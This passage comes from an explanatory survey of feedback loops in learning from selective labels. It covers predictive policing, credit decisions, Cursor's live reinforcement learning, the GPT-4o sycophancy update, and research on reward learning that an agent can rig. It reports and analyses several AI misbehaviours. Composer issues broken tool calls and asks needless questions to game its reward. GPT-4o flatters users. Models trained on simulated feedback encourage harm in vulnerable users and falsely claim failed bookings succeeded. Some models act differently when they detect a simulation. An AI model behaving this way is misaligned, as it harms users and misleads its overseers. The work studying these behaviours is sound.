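| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

In round 2 the division of patrols is exactly right. After that, B gets too many patrols, because its discoveries reflect both its slightly higher crime rate and its larger number of patrols. Each round multiplies the ratio of patrols by 1.1.

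Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's data, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They compared the Oakland region that had the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the runner-up (379) and then with a randomly chosen region (7). Estimated drug use was much more even, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day respectively. If patrols had matched estimated drug use, the top region would have received 56.7% of them in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. In both, its share moved towards 100%.

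### Discounting discoveries where patrols are frequent

The correction is to discard some discoveries before they enter the record. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball names the other district. If 90% of patrols go to A, the record keeps 10% of the discoveries made in A and 90% of those made in B. On average, district A then gains balls in proportion to

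(share of patrols in A) × λ_A × (share of patrols in B)

where λ_A is its crime rate. The expression for B has λ_B instead and the same two shares, so the shares cancel and only the crime rates count. In round 2 of the table, A's 47.6 discoveries shrink to 24.9 and B's 57.6 to 27.4. That again gives B 52.4% of patrols, and it stays there. The rule does the same job as importance weights, by throwing records away instead of weighting them.

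With this filter, the Oakland urns settled near the correct shares. The filter also works on PredPol without changes to the software, because it only alters the input. In 300 simulated years, the unfiltered predictions varied widely from run to run, while the filtered ones stayed around the correct shares but were still noisy. Some noise is unavoidable because the filter discards many discoveries, 82% of them when patrols are split 90/10 between districts with equal crime rates.

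The correction needs some patrols in every district. It also assumes that a patrol's chance of finding crime tracks the true crime rate equally well everywhere. If officers stop and search more people in one district than in the other, the extra discoveries look like extra crime, and the correction does not remove this distortion. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail without this assumption.

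### Reported crime and evidence from the field

Police departments also learn about crime from residents' calls, which arrive wherever the officers are. This is the most serious objection to the runaway result. Let w be the weight of reported crime in the data and 1 − w that of discoveries, and suppose both follow the true rates. In the urn model, A's long-run share x then satisfies

x / (1 − x) = λ_A·(w + (1 − w)·x) / [λ_B·(w + (1 − w)·(1 − x))]

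Of the two busiest Oakland regions, the top one should get 56.7% of patrols. It gets 100% if w, the weight on reported crime, is 0, 78% if w is 10%, and 60% if w is 50%. With reports included, the starting record also no longer matters. A moderate supply of accurate reports therefore removes most of the problem, at least in the urn model. Ensign and colleagues found that reports helped less in PredPol itself. Drug possession is close to the worst case because it rarely has a victim who calls the police.

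Victims' crime reports are also biased. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, models trained on these reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime (cited in Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*).

In their own simulation, Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore and sent out 40 or 400 simulated officers for 300 days. The k officers in a neighbourhood had a 1 − 0.5^k chance of detecting each crime there. A second officer therefore adds less than the first, which should slow the loop compared with the urn. In half of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The study compared its results with those from hot-spot maps, the older method, which smooth the locations of past crimes.

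Hot-spot maps, the older method, had the same feedback problem. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven scenarios and had the smallest gap in patrols between black and white neighbourhoods in five. But by the last day, a hot-spot map built on a full year of records was the most accurate in six. In most scenarios, the racial gap in patrols developed fastest with maps built on one month of records. The one-year maps tended to change slowest, as we would expect if discarding older records speeds up the feedback loop. In some cases the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the Oakland pattern doesn't carry over to every city.

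All of these are simulations. Semsar and colleagues describe one randomised field trial from 2018, in which Brantingham, Mohler and others compared days when PredPol's type of model chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did. They found no significant racial difference in arrests. But the trial didn't follow where patrols concentrated over long use, so it provides little evidence about feedback, and a model no worse than the analysts could still miss the same crime they do. The Markup notes that there are few independent reviews because the vendors have not released their raw data. It is still unknown whether a real department has gone through the full feedback loop.

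### Why a lender's wrong rejections last

In lending, nobody outside the bank reports whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a model wrongly approves a type of applicant, retraining on the defaults corrects the error, but when it wrongly rejects a type, the bank never receives evidence of the mistake.

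*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on selective labels can go badly wrong even when the population never changes. Suppose every applicant would repay. A feature x equals 1 for 10% of them and −1 for the other 90%. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and some maximum, and the bank lends if the estimate is at least 50%. If the model were trained on labels for everyone, the best θ in that range would be 0, and the bank would approve everyone. With any positive θ, the bank lends only to the 10%. They all repay, so retraining on their labels pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives each of the other applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, even though its predictions for actual borrowers are almost perfect.

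Real lending data show a milder version. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, meaning at least three months of missed payments, compared with 39% of its ordinary loans. In a simulation, a credit model appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans when tested on past approvals, but it let through 21% when tested on a fair sample of applicants.

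One cheap remedy is to guess the missing labels for rejected applicants, a form of self-training. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled all the rejected applicants "bad", the share of bad loans that a new model would approve rose from 23.9% to 31.4%. Their method, which adds only confident labels assigned by a simpler model, lowered the share to 22.1%. They conclude that such guesses have modest potential.

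### Lending at random

Accepting some applicants at random gives everyone some chance of a label, including people the model would never accept. Kozodoi and colleagues could tell which methods worked only because some applicants had been accepted this way.

Monedo's 1,967 random loans included roughly 530 more bad ones than the same number of ordinary loans would have, but the lender learned about the people it had been rejecting. It normally accepted 20 to 40% of applicants, so if the samples are comparable, between 73% and 84% of those it rejected would have fallen behind. The rest, roughly one in six to one in four, would have repaid.

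Some newer methods that seem to avoid random acceptance still depend on it. Valdrighi and colleagues train on the worst case for every rejected applicant, within limits set by similar people who got loans. They assume that the probability of repayment changes by at most some constant per unit of distance between applicants. If the constant is 0.15 and an accepted applicant has a 60% probability of repaying, the probability for a rejected applicant at distance 2 must lie between 30% and 90%. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closer than any rival to the model that full labels would give. But the constant can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues treat it as known in their main experiments, and in a further one they estimate it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

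### Optimistic labels

Pacchiano and colleagues try to explore only where it could change the model's mind. Their method, PLOT, works on each batch of applicants as follows:

1. Train a network on everyone accepted so far, and approve the applicants it favours.
2. Pick some of the rejected applicants at random and add them to the data with the pseudo-label "repays".
3. Retrain a copy of the network on the enlarged data.
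4. Approve those the copy now favours, wait for the true outcomes, and discard the pseudo-labels.

If the data contain nobody similar to an applicant, adding one invented label that says the applicant will repay is enough to get the loan approved. If 50 similar people have already defaulted, the added label makes little difference. Once a loan is made, its actual outcome replaces the invented label, whereas in ordinary self-training a wrong pseudo-label stays in the data.

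Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three public data sets, with a reward of 1 for each correct acceptance, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for a rejection. PLOT matched or beat the alternatives, including plain random exploration. When it reconsidered a rejection, it was three to five times as likely to approve someone who deserved it as someone who didn't. The data sets covered incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and handwritten digits, but not loans. Outcomes also arrived immediately, whereas a lender may wait months and approve many similar applicants in the meantime. The theoretical guarantee requires a clear gap between good and bad applicants, which credit data rarely have.

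### Learning from lenient judges

When several people make the decisions, the more lenient ones provide labels for cases that others would have refused, at no extra risk. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these labels in a method called contraction, which compares a model with a human decision-maker using only observed outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return. A strict judge releases 70 of 100, and 12 fail to return. Contraction starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases and removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest. If 10 of those 20 had failed to return, 8 failures remain among 70 releases, so the model beats the strict judge.

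Contraction can't measure how a model would perform if it released more than 90% of defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* estimates the average risk of all defendants, which the cases of a judge who released nearly everyone would reveal. It extrapolates to this imaginary judge from the way release and misconduct rates vary among real judges, so the estimate is only as good as that extrapolation.

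D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a newer approach by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compare people deciding with and without a model's advice in a randomised trial. The trial can measure exactly whether the advice improves decisions. It can only bracket the performance of the model acting alone. Against a single group of human decision-makers, the width of the bracket is

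(1 + ℓ) × (share of cases that people reject and the model would accept)

where ℓ is the cost of rejecting a good applicant, measured in units of the cost of accepting a bad one. With ℓ at 1 and a disputed share of 15%, the difference in average cost is uncertain by 0.30. Combining both arms of the trial narrows the bracket. For bail and similar decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gets only a range when judges see more than the record holds, and needs stronger assumptions for an exact answer.

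### Who bears the cost of exploring

D'Amour observes that wrongful approvals mostly hurt the lender, which can see them, while wrongful denials hurt applicants, and nobody sees them. A lender that watches only its own losses therefore has little reason to explore. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a related problem for regulators, which is that a fairness measure that depends on outcomes is a flawed training target when computed only on accepted people.

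Exploration can also harm people. A borrower who can't repay a loan approved at random still has the debt. Releasing a defendant on bail at random can endanger someone else, and a random patrol exposes residents to police contact, which Lum and Isaac link to worse physical and mental health. Valdrighi and colleagues leave these harms to future work. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to reduce them by ranking missing outcomes by how much uncertainty observing each one would remove per unit of cost. The method works for a fixed model and a fixed measure of extreme losses, and someone still has to set the cost of observing each outcome.

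## User reactions as labels: Cursor's Composer and ChatGPT

When a company trains its software on users' reactions, every answer reaches someone who could judge it, whereas a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turns away would have repaid. But most users never react, and the company has to guess what the reactions it does get mean. A programmer who deletes a suggested line of code may have found it wrong or may have changed plans.

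Cursor and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained models with users' reactions as labels. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, which reads files, edits them and runs commands at a programmer's request. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor started with a smaller model, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of reactions to learn from. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in a simplified form: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

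0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes no suggestion below that point. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures cover the same traffic, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users mostly gained by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

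In March 2026, Cursor reported that it was training Composer in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
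3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, and Cursor ships it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The speed matters because the update rule works best on data from the model it is updating. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Live data are also noisy. In a simulated coding environment, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and training can compare the attempts, but a real request produces only one attempt, so each update needs a large batch.

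In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says a model has to be good before live training can start, because people who dislike it stop using it and give no feedback. The reactions therefore come mainly from people who already like the model.

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the outcomes.

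| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error, so it is hard to say how large or certain these gains are. The waiting time needs no interpretation, but it doesn't measure the quality of the code. The other two measures are proxies, and both can improve for bad reasons.

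Suppose that out of 100 requests, 70 are straightforward and users keep 90% of the edits, while 30 are risky and users keep 40%. If the agent edits every time, users keep 75 of 100 edits. If it stops editing on the risky requests, they keep 63 of 70, so the share kept rises from 75% to 90% but users get 12 fewer useful edits. Cursor doesn't say whether it measures kept edits as a share of edits or of requests, and only a share of requests would avoid this problem. Dissatisfied follow-ups become rarer when users are happier, but also when they give up without complaining.

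### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. A call fails if it has the wrong format or names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but the rewards are enough to explain them.

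Take invented rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and a task with a 0.3 chance of success. Trying it earns on average

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A discarded example adds nothing to the update, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0, and breaking the call is better than trying by 0.4. If broken calls count as failures, they get a reward of −1, and trying is better by 0.6. In general, the expected reward for trying is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success. If broken calls are discarded, breaking the call is better whenever p is below 50%. If they get −1, trying is better whenever p is above zero.

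The incentive can be stronger than this when training subtracts the average reward, as many methods do. A discarded example then has the same effect as an average one. If the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks that stay in the data, the average reward is 0.4, and breaking the call is better for the model than attempting any task with a chance of success below 70%.

The training score improves as the agent gets worse. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance.

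| | Agent tries every task | Agent breaks its calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward on retained examples | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate on retained examples | 60% | 90% |
| Success rate on all tasks | 60% | 45% |

Importance weights can't fix this, because an example with a broken call has no chance of being selected, and reweighting the other examples can't give the broken call the penalty it should have had.

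Weighting by type of task doesn't work either. If the agent attempts only one in ten hard tasks, counting each attempt ten times would restore hard tasks to their proper share of the data. But these attempts earn −0.4 on average, so the extra weight pushes the agent even more strongly away from attempting hard tasks.

Broken calls had no reward, so Cursor included them as negative examples. It could do this because it knew what had happened on every broken call. A bank can't do the same with rejected applicants, because it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid.

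A penalty at the end of a long session may still be too weak to correct a single mistake. In its description of Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor notes that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. It therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. A teacher model that reads the hint gives the wrong tool a lower probability and valid tools a higher one. Training then moves Composer towards those probabilities for that turn only.

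### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. With the invented rewards, an edit with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a question gets 0. Unlike the broken calls, the examples where Composer asked a question stayed in the training data, but they had the wrong reward.

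This is harder to correct because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing fell steeply when left unchecked. They noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but they don't describe the new function.

One solution would be to score each request by its final outcome and subtract a small penalty, say 0.2, if the model interrupts the user with a question. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, compared with −0.4 for editing straight away. If the request was already clear and the answer only raises the chance from 80% to 85%, asking is worth 0.5 and editing straight away 0.6. Cursor may get closer to this as agents take on longer tasks. At present, users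 typically react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, and this works as intended because the user hasn't asked Tab for anything and loses little when it does nothing. But a programmer who gives Composer a task and gets a needless question back has lost time.

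### Who reacts, and what silence hides

Thumbs-up ratings come only from users who choose to click. According to ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, which summarises a discussion among Cursor's team, the team sees this as a weakness and has considered other signals: whether accepted code stays in place, whether users switch to another model, and whether they leave Cursor altogether. These signals cover people who never rate anything, but their causes are harder to identify, since someone may switch models because of the price, for example.

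Explicit reactions can be rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The messages without a heart include ones that users loved, hated or never finished reading.

Low response rates do the most harm when they differ between answers. In this invented example, 1,000 people read a candid answer and 1,000 read a flattering one.

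| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers it helped | 700 | 600 |
| Share of those who press thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Readers it did not help | 300 | 400 |
| Share of those who press thumbs-down | 2% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 7 and 6 | 18 and 4 |
| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 82% |

The flattering answer helps fewer people but gets much better ratings. Collecting more ratings would narrow the margins of error but leave the percentages the same.

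Whether weights could help depends on why people stay silent. Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, borrow a distinction from survey research. If silence is purely random, it only shrinks the data. If it depends on things the developer records, such as how long someone has had an account, it also unbalances the data, but the developer can estimate each group's response rate and weight the ratings accordingly. In the example, silence depends on how the answer made the reader feel, which the developer doesn't know for readers who left no rating.

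A system that chooses what to ask can make the problem worse. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a video service that doesn't know how long people will watch a video because few ever click on it. If the service shows the video more often to find out, it mostly gets more non-responses. Their remedy accounts for the chance of a response when choosing what to ask. It improved a model that predicts purchases on a shopping site, though it didn't help in every setting they tried. It wastes fewer requests, but it can't recover the opinions of people who never respond.

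Some systems assign a label even when the user doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of Cursor's method for code suggestions. The re-creation records a rejection if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends 15 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would count as having rejected it. Long suggestions would then look worse than they are, and training would make them rarer.

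### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the update had a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

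OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

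OpenAI's "early assessment" of the cause was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

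An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is firmer and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear how new the added reward was.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, and an example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes could add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

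| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The preferred answer changes when the weight passes 43%. Two changes that each shift 25% of the weight would look safe when tested separately, but together they would make flattery the preferred answer.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI uses such tests to look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users rate flattery highly in training, they will also rate it highly in the test, so good ratings there show only that training worked as designed. Of the evidence that did not depend on users' approval, only the testers' impressions hinted at a problem.

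OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction will be difficult because, as Han and colleagues caution, very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

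### Training on simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training can lead to. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. Training used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the bottom sixteenth as negative ones. It left out the rest, like the conversations of users who don't click. After each round, the new model held fresh conversations.

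They used four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip or table | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
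| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of all users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved normally with the rest. It could tell them apart because their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent. If it couldn't, and the reward were +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, encouraging harm would earn an average of −0.96. The model could also use an arbitrary cue, telling users apart by colour when vulnerable users' profiles featured red and the others' featured blue.

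The model could also distinguish vulnerable users from others using only the conversation. In a test where both kinds of user began with identical messages, it acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Training only on extreme ratings may have given the vulnerable users extra influence. If all their conversations were rated in the top sixteenth (6.25%), these 2% of users would supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real feedback could have a similar effect if the people most easily won over by flattery are also the most likely to give it.

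Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training worked better but not reliably. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the error messages.

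One version kept the rejected conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls, but no version was clearly the best. A program can identify every broken tool call, but a judge that recognises only obvious manipulation leaves the subtle forms in the data with their high ratings.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem. General prompts rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The added safety examples improved models' scores on these tests without making them much less harmful in the therapy setting.

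No real people took part, and some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it was unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to pleasant experiences. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real product.

### Hearts on Meta AI

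Meta's experiment did involve real users, and it measured what they gained and lost. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart, counting every message without one as a 0. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to get hearts, the average predicted score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts in live tests.

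They then made this prediction part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

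Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, but it doesn't depend on hearts. It comes from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators.

Training for hearts led to more farewells because users often gave a heart when closing a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one conversation the more heavily trained version said goodbye on almost every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The 0.95 correlation could not have been used to predict this behaviour, because it was measured on models that had not yet been trained to exploit it.

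Hearts were also biased against refusals, since users rarely give one when a chatbot turns them down, even when refusing is right. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They found that lowering the weight on hearts worked in practice against the goodbyes. They also suggest counting hearts only among answers that already score well on helpfulness, but leave this for future work.

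### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for it, because every step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a flaw. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users need working code and will object when they don't get it. Each hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

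Live use removes one source of cheating. Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in simulation that they don't use in production. The broader argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, in which case, Jackson and colleagues say, increasing it leads to a better model. In both of Composer's failures, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Broken calls produced no training signal, and Cursor noticed the decline in editing because it was tracking how often Composer edited, separately from the reward.

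ChatGPT's users were also real people, and OpenAI released the sycophantic model because those in the A/B test seemed to prefer it. A programmer can run an edit and see it fail, but someone who asks for advice on a business plan can't easily tell whether the praise is deserved. Williams and colleagues' simulated travellers couldn't see that their bookings had failed. Even in coding, an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the codebase as long as a sound one.

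But ChatGPT's users did help to expose the problem. OpenAI recognised it within two days of the full release by monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. This supports a narrower version of Cursor's claim, that users reveal a hack if enough of them have seen it and the company also listens to them outside the channel that supplies the reward. Detection also takes time, and in two days a company on a five-hour cycle could ship nine more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before.

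## Agents that learn their reward while acting on it

A chatbot trained on ratings can get more reward by pleasing the users who are easiest to please. An agent that is still learning what people want can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory of this. Developers usually learn a reward function first and then train a policy on it. The paper considers an agent that does both at once, in a single life, so its actions affect which reward function it ends up with.

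In the paper's main example, a robot has to find out from its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reward is easier to earn as a banker. If the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine, the robot earns the most reward by asking its mother.

### Rigging and influence

Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from beginning to end. A policy π picks the actions, and an environment μ supplies the observations. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each one, written ξ. A reward function R turns a history into a number. A reward-learning process ρ is a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function once the history is complete, P(R | h, ρ). The agent maximises

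V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The history h appears twice in the inner sum. R(h) measures how well the agent did according to the reward function R, and P(R | h, ρ) sets how much weight R gets. The agent can therefore raise V by scoring higher on a given reward function or by shifting weight to one that is easier to score well on.

A process is unriggable if the agent can't push the learning in a chosen direction. In symbols, the average reward function at the end,

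E(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

is the same for every policy. If it depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and experience only helps the agent discover those facts. There must be a rule η that links each environment to reward functions, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | h, ξ) · P(R | μ, η)

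Suppose a tossed coin under a cup determines which of two rewards applies. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent can only lift the cup and look, but riggable if the agent can also turn the coin over before the result counts.

### A robot that chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues put their robot on a grid of 12 squares. Money is one step north of the robot, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for each step. The first parent the robot asks determines which function applies. If it asks neither, its reward is an equal mixture of the two.

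Suppose the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". These are its main options:

| What the robot does | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Weight on banker | Score it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the money | 9.9 | −0.1 | 50% | 4.9 |
| Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 9.5 |
| Asks its father, then takes the stethoscope | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 |

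The robot already knew what its mother would answer, but the rule counts only answers it has heard, so it takes four extra steps to ask her. Going straight to the money would have been better by 0.4 under either the banker reward or the doctor reward. The robot therefore picks an action that is worse whichever reward is correct, which Armstrong and colleagues call "sacrificing reward with certainty".

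They prove that an unriggable process never leads to this. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is worse than some other policy under every candidate reward function. The relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes which reward functions it leads to.

The robot can also choose not to learn its reward function. If both parents would say "doctor", it scores at most 0.7 by asking either one. If it asks neither, half its reward still comes from the banker function, so it can score 4.9 by taking the money. It therefore avoids both parents and ends up with −0.1 under the doctor reward, which either of them would have confirmed.

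### Why uninfluenceable implies unriggable

The proof rests on a basic property of Bayesian learning, which is that nobody can expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. An agent that lifts the cup will become certain of heads or certain of tails, each with probability 1/2, and the average of those two outcomes is the 50-50 belief it started with. In general,

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · P(μ | h, ξ) = P(μ | ξ)

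The policy affects which histories occur, and so how much the agent learns, but the average of its later beliefs always equals its first belief. Putting the definition of an uninfluenceable process into the formula for E(π) and applying this rule gives

E(π) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) · Σ_R P(R | μ, η) · R

Since π has dropped out of the right-hand side, the process is unriggable.

The converse holds only under a condition. Suppose each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker". Asking either one gives the same odds, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the robot's choice of parent decides its career, so the process is influenceable. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared an unriggable process to a treatment in a medical trial that has no effect on average, and an uninfluenceable process to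 one that has no effect on any individual.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same observations and the same expected rewards. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough. In the parents example, the four existing environments are enough, but only if some of them have strange rewards. Where both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. Where both would say "doctor", the two functions swap places, and where the parents disagree, the reward is half of each function. If the robot asks its mother and hears "banker", its father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward is the average of those two cases, which is exactly the banker function.

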